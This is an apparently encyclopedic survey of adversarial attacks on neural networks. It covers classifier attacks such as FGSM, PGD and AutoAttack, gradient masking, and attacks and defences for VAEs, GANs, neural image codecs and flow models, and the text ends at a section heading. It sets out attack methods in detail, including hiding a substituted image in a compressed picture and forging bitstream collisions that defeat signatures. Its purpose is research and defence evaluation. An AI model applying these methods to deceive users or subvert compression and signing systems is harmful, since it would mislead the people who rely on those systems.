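# Adversarial attacks on generative, sequence and recurrent neural networks

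## Adversarial examples and the models they now target

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately changed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output or one the attacker chooses. In the standard illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. A person still sees a panda, but the image-recognition network changed its answer from "panda" to "gibbon", with high confidence. Szegedy and colleagues had described the effect in deep networks in 2013, and spammers had been disguising their messages from learned filters for years before that.

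Most early work on deep networks concerned image classifiers. These are feedforward networks, which pass an image of fixed size through their layers once and give it one label from a fixed list. Many networks now write text, generate pictures, transcribe speech or forecast demand, and some of them, called recurrent networks, keep a memory as they process a sequence. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues adapted the classifier attacks to recurrent networks in 2016, and *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) was among the first papers on attacking networks that generate images. Most attacks on these other networks modify an attack on a classifier, so this section starts with classifiers.

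### The attack as an optimisation problem

A classifier takes an input $x$, which is a list of $n$ numbers such as pixel values, and computes a score $g_j(x)$ for each class $j$. Its answer is the class with the highest score. Suppose that answer is the true label $y$. The attacker wants a nearby input $x'$ that gets a different answer. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, state the usual conditions:

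$$\arg\max_j g_j(x') \neq y, \qquad \|x'-x\|_p \le \epsilon, \qquad x' \in [0,1]^n.$$

The last condition requires a valid image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. The middle one sets the perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the largest change the attacker may make, as measured by some norm. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value. The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so it lets the attacker alter a few pixels a lot and leave the rest alone. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget is 8/255, which lets each colour value change by at most 8 on the 0 to 255 scale used in image files. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes, the usual budget is 4/255.

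A label either flips or does not, which gives an optimiser nothing to climb. Attackers therefore maximise a smooth stand-in, the loss $L$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\delta$ for the perturbation. The loss is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true label. This is the untargeted attack, in which any error will do. In a targeted attack the attacker picks a label $t$ and minimises $L(\theta, x+\delta, t)$ instead. One can also turn the problem around, as Kos, Fischer and Song do, and look for the smallest change that produces the error.

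Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones, and sometimes only they are meaningful. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out that mistaking a German shepherd for a Dobermann is not an interesting failure for an ImageNet classifier. For ImageNet, they expect attackers to solve the targeted problem but defenders to resist untargeted attacks.

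### One gradient step, then many

Goodfellow and colleagues used simple arithmetic to explain why such small changes can matter. Suppose a model multiplies each of 100 inputs by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results, and an attacker can move each input by 0.05. The attacker raises every input with a positive weight and lowers every input with a negative one. Each move adds 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 to the score, so all 100 add 0.5. If the model answers "yes" when the score is above zero, an example that scored −0.3 now scores 0.2, and the answer changes to "yes".

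Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel, typically moving the score by about 0.05. The attacker's advantage comes entirely from making every change push the score in the same direction. This advantage grows with the number of inputs. For $n$ inputs with average weight size $m$, the shift is $\epsilon m n$, and even a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network for handwritten digits on images with added random noise of the attacker's size. It still misread 86.2% of adversarial examples, against 89.4% when trained without the noise.

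In a deep network the gradient of the loss with respect to the input plays the part of the weights. The fast gradient sign method moves every input by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The fast gradient sign method takes one forward and one backward pass. For a linear model with two classes, it finds the worst perturbation within the $\ell_\infty$ budget exactly. For a deep network it is an approximation, and perhaps a poorer one than its success suggests. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are less linear along the fast gradient sign direction than along a random one, which is the opposite of what the linear explanation needs. The arithmetic above shows how small changes can add up, but it does not settle why deep networks are vulnerable.

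If the network bends, the obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(k)}, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is a projection that brings out-of-range values back within the budget and the valid pixel range. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, this is clipping. The attack often starts from a random point inside the budget. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) uses a typical recipe during training, with ten steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. Four steps can reach the edge of the budget, and the others let the attack revise its changes to individual pixels.

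PGD became the standard attack largely because of an experiment by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. The conjecture applies only to networks whose gradients carry useful information, which turned out to be a serious restriction.

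### What the attacker knows, and how defences mislead

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its weights, and can compute the gradients above. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send queries or has no access at all. The US standards agency NIST (2025) treats black-box attacks as more practical and white-box attacks mainly as a way to test the worst case.

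An attacker without access can still build an adversarial example on a model of their own and hope that it works on the victim's. This is transfer, and it works often enough to matter. In one test by Goodfellow and colleagues, examples built on one digit classifier caused a 40.9% error rate on another. (For a defence, transfer means success on an architecture for which nobody designed it.)

Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes the gradients useless to an attacker without making the model any more stable. White-box attacks then fail, and the defence looks strong. Athalye and colleagues sort the causes into non-differentiable or numerically unstable operations, randomness at test time, and very deep computation in which gradients vanish or explode. The last arises when a defence runs a network repeatedly and feeds each output back in, which amounts to running one extremely deep network.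 Several of the models below have this structure even without a defence.

Signs of gradient masking include a one-step attack beating PGD, a black-box attack beating a white-box one, and an attack with an unlimited perturbation budget failing on some inputs. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of those completely and one partially, in part by repairing the gradients in simple ways. When an operation had no useful derivative, they ran it as usual in the forward pass and used a smooth approximation in the backward pass. When a defence was random, they averaged gradients over many draws.

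An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence it faces, and is difficult to do well. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), even though the defences' inventors had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and the team concluded that designing such attacks cannot be automated.

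Croce and Hein automated a useful part of it anyway. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that halve the step size when progress stalls and restart from the best point so far. They differ in their loss, because cross-entropy has a flaw: a defender can multiply all the scores by a large constant, which changes no answer but drives the computed gradient to zero. The replacement loss divides the constant out:

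$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{g_y - \max_{j\neq y} g_j}{g_{\pi_1} - g_{\pi_3}},$$

where $g_{\pi_1}$ and $g_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses queries and no gradients, so masking cannot stop it. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on more than 50 published models and found lower robust accuracy, meaning accuracy on inputs under attack, than the original papers had reported in all but two cases. For 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. They offer AutoAttack as a minimum test, which seems right. Huang and colleagues note that RobustBench, the public leaderboard built on it, excludes defences that use randomness or optimisation loops at test time, since those need more careful and costly attacks.

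The defence that has survived best is adversarial training, which means training the model on adversarial examples generated as training proceeds. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

In adversarial training, the inner maximisation is the attack, in practice a few steps of PGD on each training image. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed images. In 2017 this gave 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attack tried, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claim.

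Progress since then has been slow. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that, as of July 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench scores 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack. On ImageNet the best model scores 78.80% and 62.12%, and its clean accuracy is 12.2 points below that of the best ordinary classifier. The leaderboard's newest entry dates from 2024. Huang and colleagues have since reported 95.13% clean and 72.03% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which improves only the clean score. After a decade of work on small images with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the most robust model still misclassifies about a quarter of them under attack. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes even this "toy" problem as largely unsolved.

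### Recurrent, generative and autoregressive models

A **recurrent neural network** processes a sequence $x_1, x_2, \dots$ one element at a time and keeps a hidden state $h_t$, a vector that serves as its memory of the input so far:

$$h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b), \qquad o_t = V h_t.$$

The weights $W$, $U$, $V$ and $b$ are the same at every step, and $o_t$ is the output. Unrolling means writing the network as a deep feedforward one with a layer per time step, so that gradients can flow back through it. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a second memory vector $c_t$ and gates, which are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1 computed from $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$:

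$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t, \qquad h_t = u_t \odot \tanh(c_t).$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes element-by-element multiplication. The forget gate $f_t$ controls how much of the old memory to keep, the input gate $i_t$ controls how much of the new candidate $\tilde{c}_t$ to add, and the output gate $u_t$ controls how much of the memory to output. When $f_t$ is near 1 and $i_t$ is near 0, the memory stays almost unchanged.

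A **state-space model**, or SSM, is a recent kind of recurrent model that drops the tanh from the update:

$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t, \qquad o_t = C h_t.$$

The non-linear operations come between layers. In S4, an early and influential SSM, the matrices stay fixed along the sequence. In its successor Mamba, the effective $A$ and $B$, as well as $C$, depend on the current input, so the input affects how much the state retains.

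A **variational autoencoder**, or VAE, has two halves. An encoder maps an input $x$ to a distribution over latent codes, short vectors that summarise the input, and a decoder maps a code back to an output $\hat{x}$. In the common Gaussian version the encoder returns a mean $\mu(x)$ and a spread $\sigma(x)$, and the model draws random noise $\eta$ to pick a code:

$$z = \mu(x) + \sigma(x)\odot\eta, \qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I), \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{dec}(z).$$

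Training maximises $\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x|z)] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}[q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)]$. The first term rewards faithful reconstruction, and the second penalises the encoder's distribution $q(z|x)$ for differing from a fixed prior $p(z)$, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$.

A **diffusion model** generates by removing noise. During training one takes a clean image $x_0$ and mixes in noise at level $t$, which here counts noise levels and not positions in a sequence:

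$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\eta.$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ rises. A network $\eta_\theta(x_t,t)$ learns to predict the noise by minimising $\|\eta-\eta_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2$. To generate a sample, the model starts from pure noise and applies this network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time. Latent diffusion models train and generate on the latent codes of an autoencoder instead of on pixels.

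An **autoregressive model** produces a sequence piece by piece and feeds each piece back as input. It factorises the probability of the whole sequence:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

In a language model each $x_t$ is a token, meaning a word or word fragment from a fixed vocabulary. In a forecasting model it may be tomorrow's electricity demand. The categories overlap, since a recurrent network, an SSM or a transformer can compute the conditional probabilities. A transformer uses earlier tokens directly and needs no single state vector.

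### Where the classifier's assumptions fail

A classifier returns one label, but a language model returns free text and a VAE returns an image, so the attacker must define a wrong output before there is a loss to maximise. Rando and colleagues add that the perturbation budget, which limits how much the attacker may change the input, is also less useful for chatbots. Classifier attacks need the limit because a picture of a cat that has been changed into a picture of a dog should be labelled a dog, whereas a harmful answer from a chatbot is unwelcome whatever the prompt.

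Generative and sequence models differ from image classifiers in ways that change how an attacker can target them. Text consists of a variable number of discrete tokens, so an attacker can't make small numerical changes to it as they can to pixels. VAEs, diffusion models and models that sample forecasts draw fresh noise on each run, so the attacker has to shift a distribution of outputs, whereas a classifier normally gives the same answer to the same image. In a recurrent model, a change at one step can affect every later output through the hidden state. Autoregressive models also vary in how much computation they do, unlike a classifier, because they keep generating until they produce a stop token. An attacker can therefore try to increase their running time and electricity use, whether or not the answer is right.

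## Attacks on autoencoders, GANs and flow models

Kos and colleagues consider an attack on two people who use a VAE to save bandwidth. The sender encodes a picture and transmits only the latent code, which the receiver decodes to get the picture back. The attacker cannot interfere with the transmission but has a copy of the VAE. The attacker puts a slightly altered picture of a kitten on a web page, and when the sender passes it on, the receiver sees something else, perhaps a request to send money to the attacker's bank account. The sender and receiver may also be the same person, who compresses surveillance video to disk and decodes it later.

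Someone has to judge whether the picture that comes out counts as a success. Write $G(x)=\mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(x))$ for the round trip through the VAE. The attacker looks for the smallest change that makes the round trip produce a picture of the chosen class $y_t$:

$$\min_{x'}\; L(x,x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{ORACLE}\big(G(x')\big)=y_t.$$

$L$ is a distance between images, and the oracle is anything that reliably tells the target class from the rest. An attacker who needs one good example can act as the oracle and pick the best one by eye. The definition assumes that the VAE can reproduce the target class. The class need not be an obvious one. For example, a forger might want the same digit in different handwriting.

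### Three attacks on the round trip

Because a hard constraint is awkward to optimise, Kos and colleagues minimise $\lambda L(x,x') + \mathcal{L}(x')$, where $\lambda$ weights the penalty for changing the input. Their three attacks differ only in the loss $\mathcal{L}$.

The **classifier attack** freezes the VAE and trains a small classifier $f$ on its latent codes. The loss is the cross-entropy between $f(\mathrm{enc}(x'))$ and the target label, so any existing attack on classifiers can be used. The attacker needs labelled examples of the target class and at least one other class.

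The **VAE-loss attack** needs only a target picture $x_t$. The attacker computes its reconstruction $\hat{x}_t$ once, then uses the VAE's own training loss with $\hat{x}_t$ in place of the original:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{VAE}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(z|x')\,\|\,p(z)\big] + H\big[\hat{x}_t,\, G(x')\big],$$

where $H$ is the cross-entropy between the two pictures. Every optimisation step runs the decoder.

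The **latent attack** skips the decoder. The attacker encodes the target picture as $z_t$ and pulls the code of the altered picture towards it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{latent}} = \big\|z_t - \mathrm{enc}(x')\big\|_2.$$

If the two codes match, the decoder must return the same picture for both.

Kos and colleagues ran the attacks mainly on a VAE-GAN. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell real pictures from generated ones. A VAE-GAN adds a discriminator to a VAE to make its reconstructions sharper. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CelebA (celebrity faces).

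| Attack | MNIST: mean $\ell_2$ change | MNIST: seconds per 1,000 examples | SVHN: mean $\ell_2$ change | SVHN: seconds per 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 3.36 | 277 | 1.77 | 274 |
| VAE loss | 3.68 | 734 | 2.36 | 895 |
| Latent | 2.96 | 236 | 2.80 | 242 |

These changes are noticeable. The latent attack's L2 distortion of 2.96 on MNIST is a root-mean-square change of 0.105 per pixel, about a tenth of the range from black to white. Random noise of the same size barely changes the reconstructions, so the attack does exploit the network. On SVHN, however, two of twelve altered images already looked like the target digit before encoding.

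The table also makes the classifier attack look better than it is. The attack made the smallest changes on SVHN because none of the values of $\lambda$ that Kos and colleagues tried was effective there. On MNIST it fooled the added classifier every time, but many of the pictures did not decode to the target digit. When the target was 4, most looked like a 5. The classifier gives confident answers for codes far from its training data, and the decoder cannot turn such codes into a plausible digit.

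On MNIST, the VAE-loss and latent attacks did about equally well. On SVHN, with the same target picture, roughly 85 of 100 reconstructions from the latent attack were convincing zeros, compared with about 5 of 100 from the VAE-loss attack. On CelebA, the VAE-loss attack did better, giving closer likenesses of the target face with a smaller change to the input (8.98 compared with 9.78). The paper's summary nonetheless describes the latent attack as consistently the best. The results support the narrower conclusion that the latent attack is three to four times faster than the VAE-loss attack, and that which of the two works better depends on the data.

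### Measuring success without labels

Kos and colleagues score thousands of attacks by feeding each reconstruction back through the encoder, classifying the resulting code, and counting how often the predicted class differs from the true class and how often it matches the target class. This method needs labels, and if the attacker's target is an image of a zero, any zero counts as a success, even one that looks little like the target image. Faces have no natural classes, so they compared the CelebA results by eye.

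Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, had meanwhile attacked the latent code in a slightly different way. Since a VAE's encoder returns a distribution, they matched distributions:

$$\min_{\delta}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(z|x+\delta)\,\|\,q(z|x_t)\big] + C\,\|\delta\|,$$

with pixel values kept in range. Finding no natural point at which to declare success, they repeated the attack for 100 values of $C$ on each of 25 pairs of pictures. For every run they plotted how far the input had moved against how far the output still was from the target.

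In the plots, the output's resemblance to the target grows in proportion to the change in the input, and at no point does a small change suddenly swap one picture for another. Tabacof and colleagues concluded that autoencoders are much harder to fool than classifiers. They then found the same linear trade-off inside classifiers, in the raw scores before the last layer turns them into probabilities. But a classifier's answer flips once one score overtakes another, while an attack on an autoencoder has to move the output all the way to the target picture.

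Attacking the output directly only blurred the reconstruction in their experiments. Kos and colleagues say this attack sounds like their own VAE-loss attack, which they call very successful, but their SVHN result of 5 zeros in 100 looks more like the blurring.

*Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders* (Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle, 2018) summarised the distortion–distortion plots in a single number, the area under the curve (AUDDC). The horizontal axis shows the size of the change to the input, from zero up to the distance between the original and the target, which is enough to turn one into the other. The vertical axis shows how far the output is from the target. It runs from the distance for the VAE's reconstruction of the target, the best an attacker can hope for, up to the distance for its reconstruction of the original. The area is 1 if the attack has no effect. Multiplied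 by 100, the scores run from 0 for a model with no resistance to 100 for one with full resistance. The measure needs no labels and no threshold for success, and later work on defences has used it, including *Double Backpropagation for Training Autoencoders against Adversarial Attack* (2020).

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues used it to compare plain and convolutional VAEs with DRAW, a recurrent VAE that paints a picture over several steps. DRAW uses LSTMs and an attention mechanism that selects which patch to read and write next. They report that DRAW resists attack far better and that both its recurrence and its attention help. Average scores over three datasets, with higher meaning more resistant, were:

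| Model | Latent attack | Output attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 25 | 27 |
| Convolutional VAE | 27 | 33 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 75 | 26 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, with attention | 95 | 47 |

The full DRAW's score of 95 overstates its robustness, because an attacker can choose the more effective attack for each model. Under the stronger attack it scores 47, still the best of the four models. Without attention it scores 26, no better than a plain VAE. The sixteen recurrent steps protected DRAW against attacks using one form of the loss but not the other. Even so, no attack in the study reproduced the target well without visibly changing the input.

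Two newer measures drop the target as well. One is to compare the reconstructions of the clean and the altered picture with a similarity index. *NIC-RobustBench* (2025), a toolkit for testing neural image compression, subtracts quality scores:

$$\delta_{\mathrm{score}} = FR\big(x, C(x)\big) - FR\big(x', C(x')\big),$$

where $C$ is the round trip through the codec and $FR$ rates a picture against its original. A high value means that compression damaged the altered picture more than the clean one. The score ignores how visible the alteration was, so it has to be read beside the perturbation budget.

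### Learned image compression

Sending pictures as latent codes was a thought experiment in 2017. According to *T-MLA* (2025), neural codecs now match or beat H.266, the newest conventional standard, over a wide range of file sizes. There is also a JPEG standard for learned compression. A neural codec is an autoencoder that also rounds the latent code to whole numbers and packs them into a bitstream with an entropy coder, which uses fewer bits for more likely values. Sender and receiver need the same weights, so the weights of a standard codec have to be public. White-box attacks are therefore realistic here, though they often aren't for classifiers.

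Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Control Your View*, carried out the kitten scenario on full-size photographs. Earlier attackers had swapped whole pictures only on 28-by-28 digits, and ordinary PGD fails on a 768-by-512 photograph, which has over a million values. The explanation starts from what a codec is for. Its output nearly equals its input, so $f(x)=x+r$ with a small error $r$. If the attacker minimises the squared distance between the output and the target $x_t$, the direction of improvement is then approximately

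$$x_t - x,$$

and PGD walks straight from the original towards the target until the budget stops it. The result is the original photograph with a faint ghost of the target on top, which the codec reproduces faithfully. The gradient is accurate, and following it gets the attacker nowhere.

Successful examples lie in narrow regions where the codec stops copying and starts to amplify. Large steps find such a region but then overshoot inside it, while small steps never leave the place where PGD got stuck. In one 500-step run, a step size of 0.01 escaped but could not settle, and 0.005 did not escape. Liang and colleagues start with large steps and halve them after each fifth of the run, and this change alone was enough for the attack to succeed. With a budget of 0.10 (about 25/255), the decoded pictures had average signal-to-noise ratios against the target of 18.3 to 23.2 decibels on four codecs,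 or a typical pixel error of 12% to 7% of the full range. At that level the copy is poor, but the target is clearly recognisable.

At its best settings, the attack takes 1,500 to 40,000 steps per picture, an amount of computation that Liang and colleagues liken to training a small model. The altered pictures also compress badly. Their size rose from 0.11 to 2.6 bits per pixel on one codec and from 0.72 to 4.6 on another, and a third codec could not finish encoding within five minutes. A sender who uses the first codec to save bandwidth might well notice a file 24 times its normal size.

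In *Bitstream Collisions in Neural Image Compression via Adversarial Perturbations*, Madden, Dorje and Li (2025) set the stricter goal of finding two pictures that look different but compress to identical bitstreams. This matters when a system signs or hashes the compressed file, since one signature would cover both pictures. The rounding and packing stages have no useful gradient, so the attack ignores them and minimises the distance between the two codes before rounding, as the latent attack does. Plain gradient descent either stalled or turned the picture into the target. Changing only one in every three rows of pixels fixed both problems. The method sets no perturbation budget and stops once the bitstreams match.

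Madden and colleagues found their defence by accident. Collisions appeared only after they switched off a reduced-precision mode on their graphics processors, so they propose running part of the codec at half precision. At reduced precision the loss became just as small, but the bitstreams almost never matched exactly. This protects a signature better than it protects a viewer, who should still see something close to the attacker's picture if the two codes are nearly equal.

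*T-MLA* shapes the perturbation in the wavelet domain, which separates coarse from fine detail, to hide it better than pixel-by-pixel noise. *NIC-RobustBench* finds generative codecs especially vulnerable and attributes this to their use of a code that summarises the entire image, so that a small change can affect everything at once. *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (2026), a survey, identifies whether attacks transfer between models as the important question for an attacker who lacks the exact weights. Latent diffusion models begin with an encoder of the same family, which exposes them to the same kind of attack.

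### Attacks on the decoder's own input

An attacker who can reach the latent code in transit need not alter the picture at all. Lu and Chen (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, look for a code near the original $z_0$ that spoils the output most:

$$\max_{\|z-z_0\|\le\epsilon} D\big(\mathrm{dec}(z),\,\mathrm{dec}(z_0)\big).$$

$D$ is the mean squared error, and the attack uses ten steps of PGD. The targeted version minimises the distance from $\mathrm{dec}(z)$ to a chosen image. On MNIST, with an all-black target, the reconstructions were nearly black at $\epsilon=1$. That budget is large for a code of ten numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, whose typical norm is about 3. Lu and Chen tested a white-box attack, since their PGD needs gradients through the decoder, although they say that the attacker needs only the decoder's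 outputs.

They also compared VAEs with deterministic autoencoders trained on the same losses. The deterministic models were slightly more robust on MNIST, with an area score of 0.049 against 0.043, but the gap nearly disappeared on CelebA (0.0376 against 0.0375), where the codes are longer. Adversarial training of the decoder on perturbed codes helped against attacks near the training budget of 0.05. Against much stronger attacks, one of the two quality measures was worse than without adversarial training.

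A tampered code may also be hard to notice from the decoder's output alone. Creswell, Bharath and Sengupta (2017), in *LatentPoison*, perturbed VAE codes so that the decoded picture changed class while a classifier's confidence stayed about the same.

A GAN has no encoder, and its generator turns a random vector into a picture by a fixed rule, so an attacker can change only that vector at run time. *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models* (2019) searches for vectors that force a generator to produce pictures unlike anything in its training data. A Progressive GAN trained only on CelebA faces produced images that were not faces at all. The quality of these images depends strongly on the dimensions of the latent vector and the picture. The usual perturbation budget means little here because the vector has no original to resemble. A more sensible limit would require the vector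 to look like an ordinary random draw.

### Attacks on the likelihood of flow models

Flow models are generative models built from invertible layers. A flow turns a latent vector $z$ into a picture $x=f(z)$, and since every step can be undone, one can compute the exact probability density of any picture:

$$\log p(x) = \log p(z) - \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f(z)}{\partial z}\right|.$$

This makes flows attractive for detecting anomalies, for example in medical imaging, where a scan with a low likelihood needs a second look. Likelihood is usually reported as negative log-likelihood in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits the model would need to store each colour value. An uncompressed file uses 8, and lower numbers mean a more plausible picture.

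*Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models* (Pope, Balaji and Feizi, 2019) applies PGD to a flow model's log-likelihood instead of a classifier's loss, either to make ordinary pictures less likely under the model or to make meaningless images more likely. For GLOW trained on CIFAR-10, the attack raised the average score of real pictures, where higher means less likely, from 3.4 to 6.3 with a perturbation budget of 1/255, to 320 at 4/255, and to two million at 8/255. The score of one perturbed picture of a frog rose from 1.6 to only 150, which suggests that a few extreme pictures drive the average. An image of pure noise scored 4.2 after the opposite attack, close to the score of real photographs. For RealNVP, another flow model, the attack raised the score on CelebA from 2.9 to 24.9, while random noise of the same size raised it to 5.8.

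A simple case shows where the sensitivity comes from. Suppose the flow is linear, so that the model is a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $K$. Up to a constant, the log-likelihood is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu)^{T}K^{-1}(x-\mu).$$

For a picture at the mean, the worst perturbation points along the direction in which the data vary least. Moving 0.1 in a direction with variance 1 lowers the log-likelihood by 0.005, while moving the same distance in a direction with variance 0.0001 lowers it by 50. Real pictures have many low-variance directions because neighbouring pixels are nearly always alike, and a model that has learned this well assigns a much lower likelihood to pictures that depart from it even slightly.

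In the round Gaussian case, where the variance is $\sigma^2$ in every direction, Pope and colleagues prove that adversarial training works by inflating the variance. After $m$ rounds it is $\sigma^2(1+\alpha)^m$, where $\alpha$ depends on the budget, and an attack of length $\epsilon$ lowers the log-likelihood by

$$\frac{2\epsilon\|x-\mu\|+\epsilon^2}{2\sigma^2(1+\alpha)^m}.$$

A wider distribution is less sensitive but fits clean data worse. GLOW showed the same tradeoff. Adversarial training lowered its score at 8/255 to 5.8 but raised its clean score from 3.4 to 4.7. Training on equal parts clean and perturbed pictures gave a better balance, with 3.6 on clean pictures and 5.9 under attack, although this kind of mixed training is known to fail for classifiers. In the linear analysis, adversarial training does not protect against an attacker who adds the same perturbation to every picture,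 because it only shifts the mean and the same perturbation works again on the retrained model.

### Defences built for VAEs

Most VAE defences try to give similar pictures similar codes. The simplest, $\beta$-VAE, multiplies the Kullback–Leibler term of the training loss by a factor $\beta$ above 1, and $\beta$-TCVAE puts the extra weight only on statistical dependence between the components of the code. In *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022) tested both against an untargeted attack, which maximises the divergence between the codes of the clean and altered pictures under a fixed limit on the size of the alteration. An earlier version by Kos and colleagues failed because nothing bounded the distance it maximised. Kuzina and colleagues measured the similarity of the two reconstructions on a scale where 1 means identical.

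When each pixel could change by up to 0.2 on MNIST, similarity rose from 0.36 for a plain VAE to 0.50 for $\beta$-VAE and 0.46 for $\beta$-TCVAE. Both did worse than the plain VAE on Fashion MNIST, which contains pictures of clothes. They also reconstruct clean pictures less accurately, with MNIST errors above 820, compared with 579 for the plain VAE. Lu and Chen found that raising $\beta$ from 1 to 50 in a $\beta$-TCVAE made it easier to attack through the code, even though earlier work had found that a larger $\beta$ helped against altered pictures. A defender therefore has to know whether the attacker can alter the picture or the code.

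Smooth encoders go further and train the encoder against PGD attacks so that its codes change little. On coloured MNIST digits, a classifier reading the codes kept 87% accuracy at a budget of 0.2, against 2% for a plain VAE. However, the reconstruction error was about five times as large, and Kuzina and colleagues suspect a mistake in the published figures, so the comparison remains unsettled. A related approach limits how fast the outputs of the encoder and decoder can change, which also makes certified bounds possible.

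Hierarchical VAEs use several layers of codes, which lets the encoder approximate the right distribution of codes more closely. This helps in theory, but Kuzina and colleagues still changed the reconstructions of NVAE, a deep hierarchical model, by attacking its top layers with a budget of 0.05.

Their own defence leaves training alone and repairs the code afterwards. The encoder guesses a code quickly, but the decoder implies its own answer to the same question, the true posterior:

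$$p(z|x') \propto p(x'|z)\,p(z).$$

The attack fools the encoder. It does much less to the posterior, because a code scores well there only if it decodes to something resembling $x'$, and $x'$ still looks like the original picture. So the defender starts from the encoder's bad code and moves it towards more probable ones. The tool is Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC, which wanders through the possible codes and spends most of its time where the probability is high. In the Hamiltonian version used here, the code moves like a ball on a landscape of height

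$$U(z) = -\ln p(x'|z) - \ln p(z).$$

Each round gives the ball a random push, follows its path for a few small steps, and then accepts or rejects the new position by a random rule.

Kuzina and colleagues prove that the distance between the repaired distribution of codes and the encoder's distribution for the clean picture is at most the sum of three terms. The first shrinks as the chain runs longer, the second reflects how badly the encoder approximates the posterior even without an attack, and the third goes to zero as the perturbation does. The third term is the weak one, because the proof covers only vanishingly small perturbations but the experiments used budgets of 0.1 and 0.2.

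In those experiments, similarity at a budget of 0.2 rose from 0.36 to 0.76 on MNIST and from 0.19 to 0.90 on coloured MNIST, but only from 0.47 to 0.54 on Fashion MNIST. Clean reconstructions also improved slightly. Classification from the codes gained much less. On MNIST, accuracy under attack rose from 5% to 19%, while accuracy on clean digits fell from 90% to 76%. On coloured MNIST, accuracy on clean digits fell from 100% to 42%. The paper says that performance on unattacked inputs does not suffer, but this holds only for reconstruction, not classification. The repair also takes time, as the speed tests used 100 to 1,000 rounds per input.

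The main results assume that the attacker does not know about the repair. When Kuzina and colleagues gave the attacker that knowledge, the attack became much harder, which they take as evidence for the defence. They may be right, but the difficulty could also come from gradient masking. The repair combines random pushes, an accept-or-reject rule with no useful derivative, and a long chain of repeated computation, which are the three causes of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues had listed four years earlier. An attacker who averaged over the randomness and approximated the steps that are hard to differentiate might do much better. Kuzina and colleagues leave more sophisticated adaptive attacks to future work.

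## Computing attack gradients through a recurrent network

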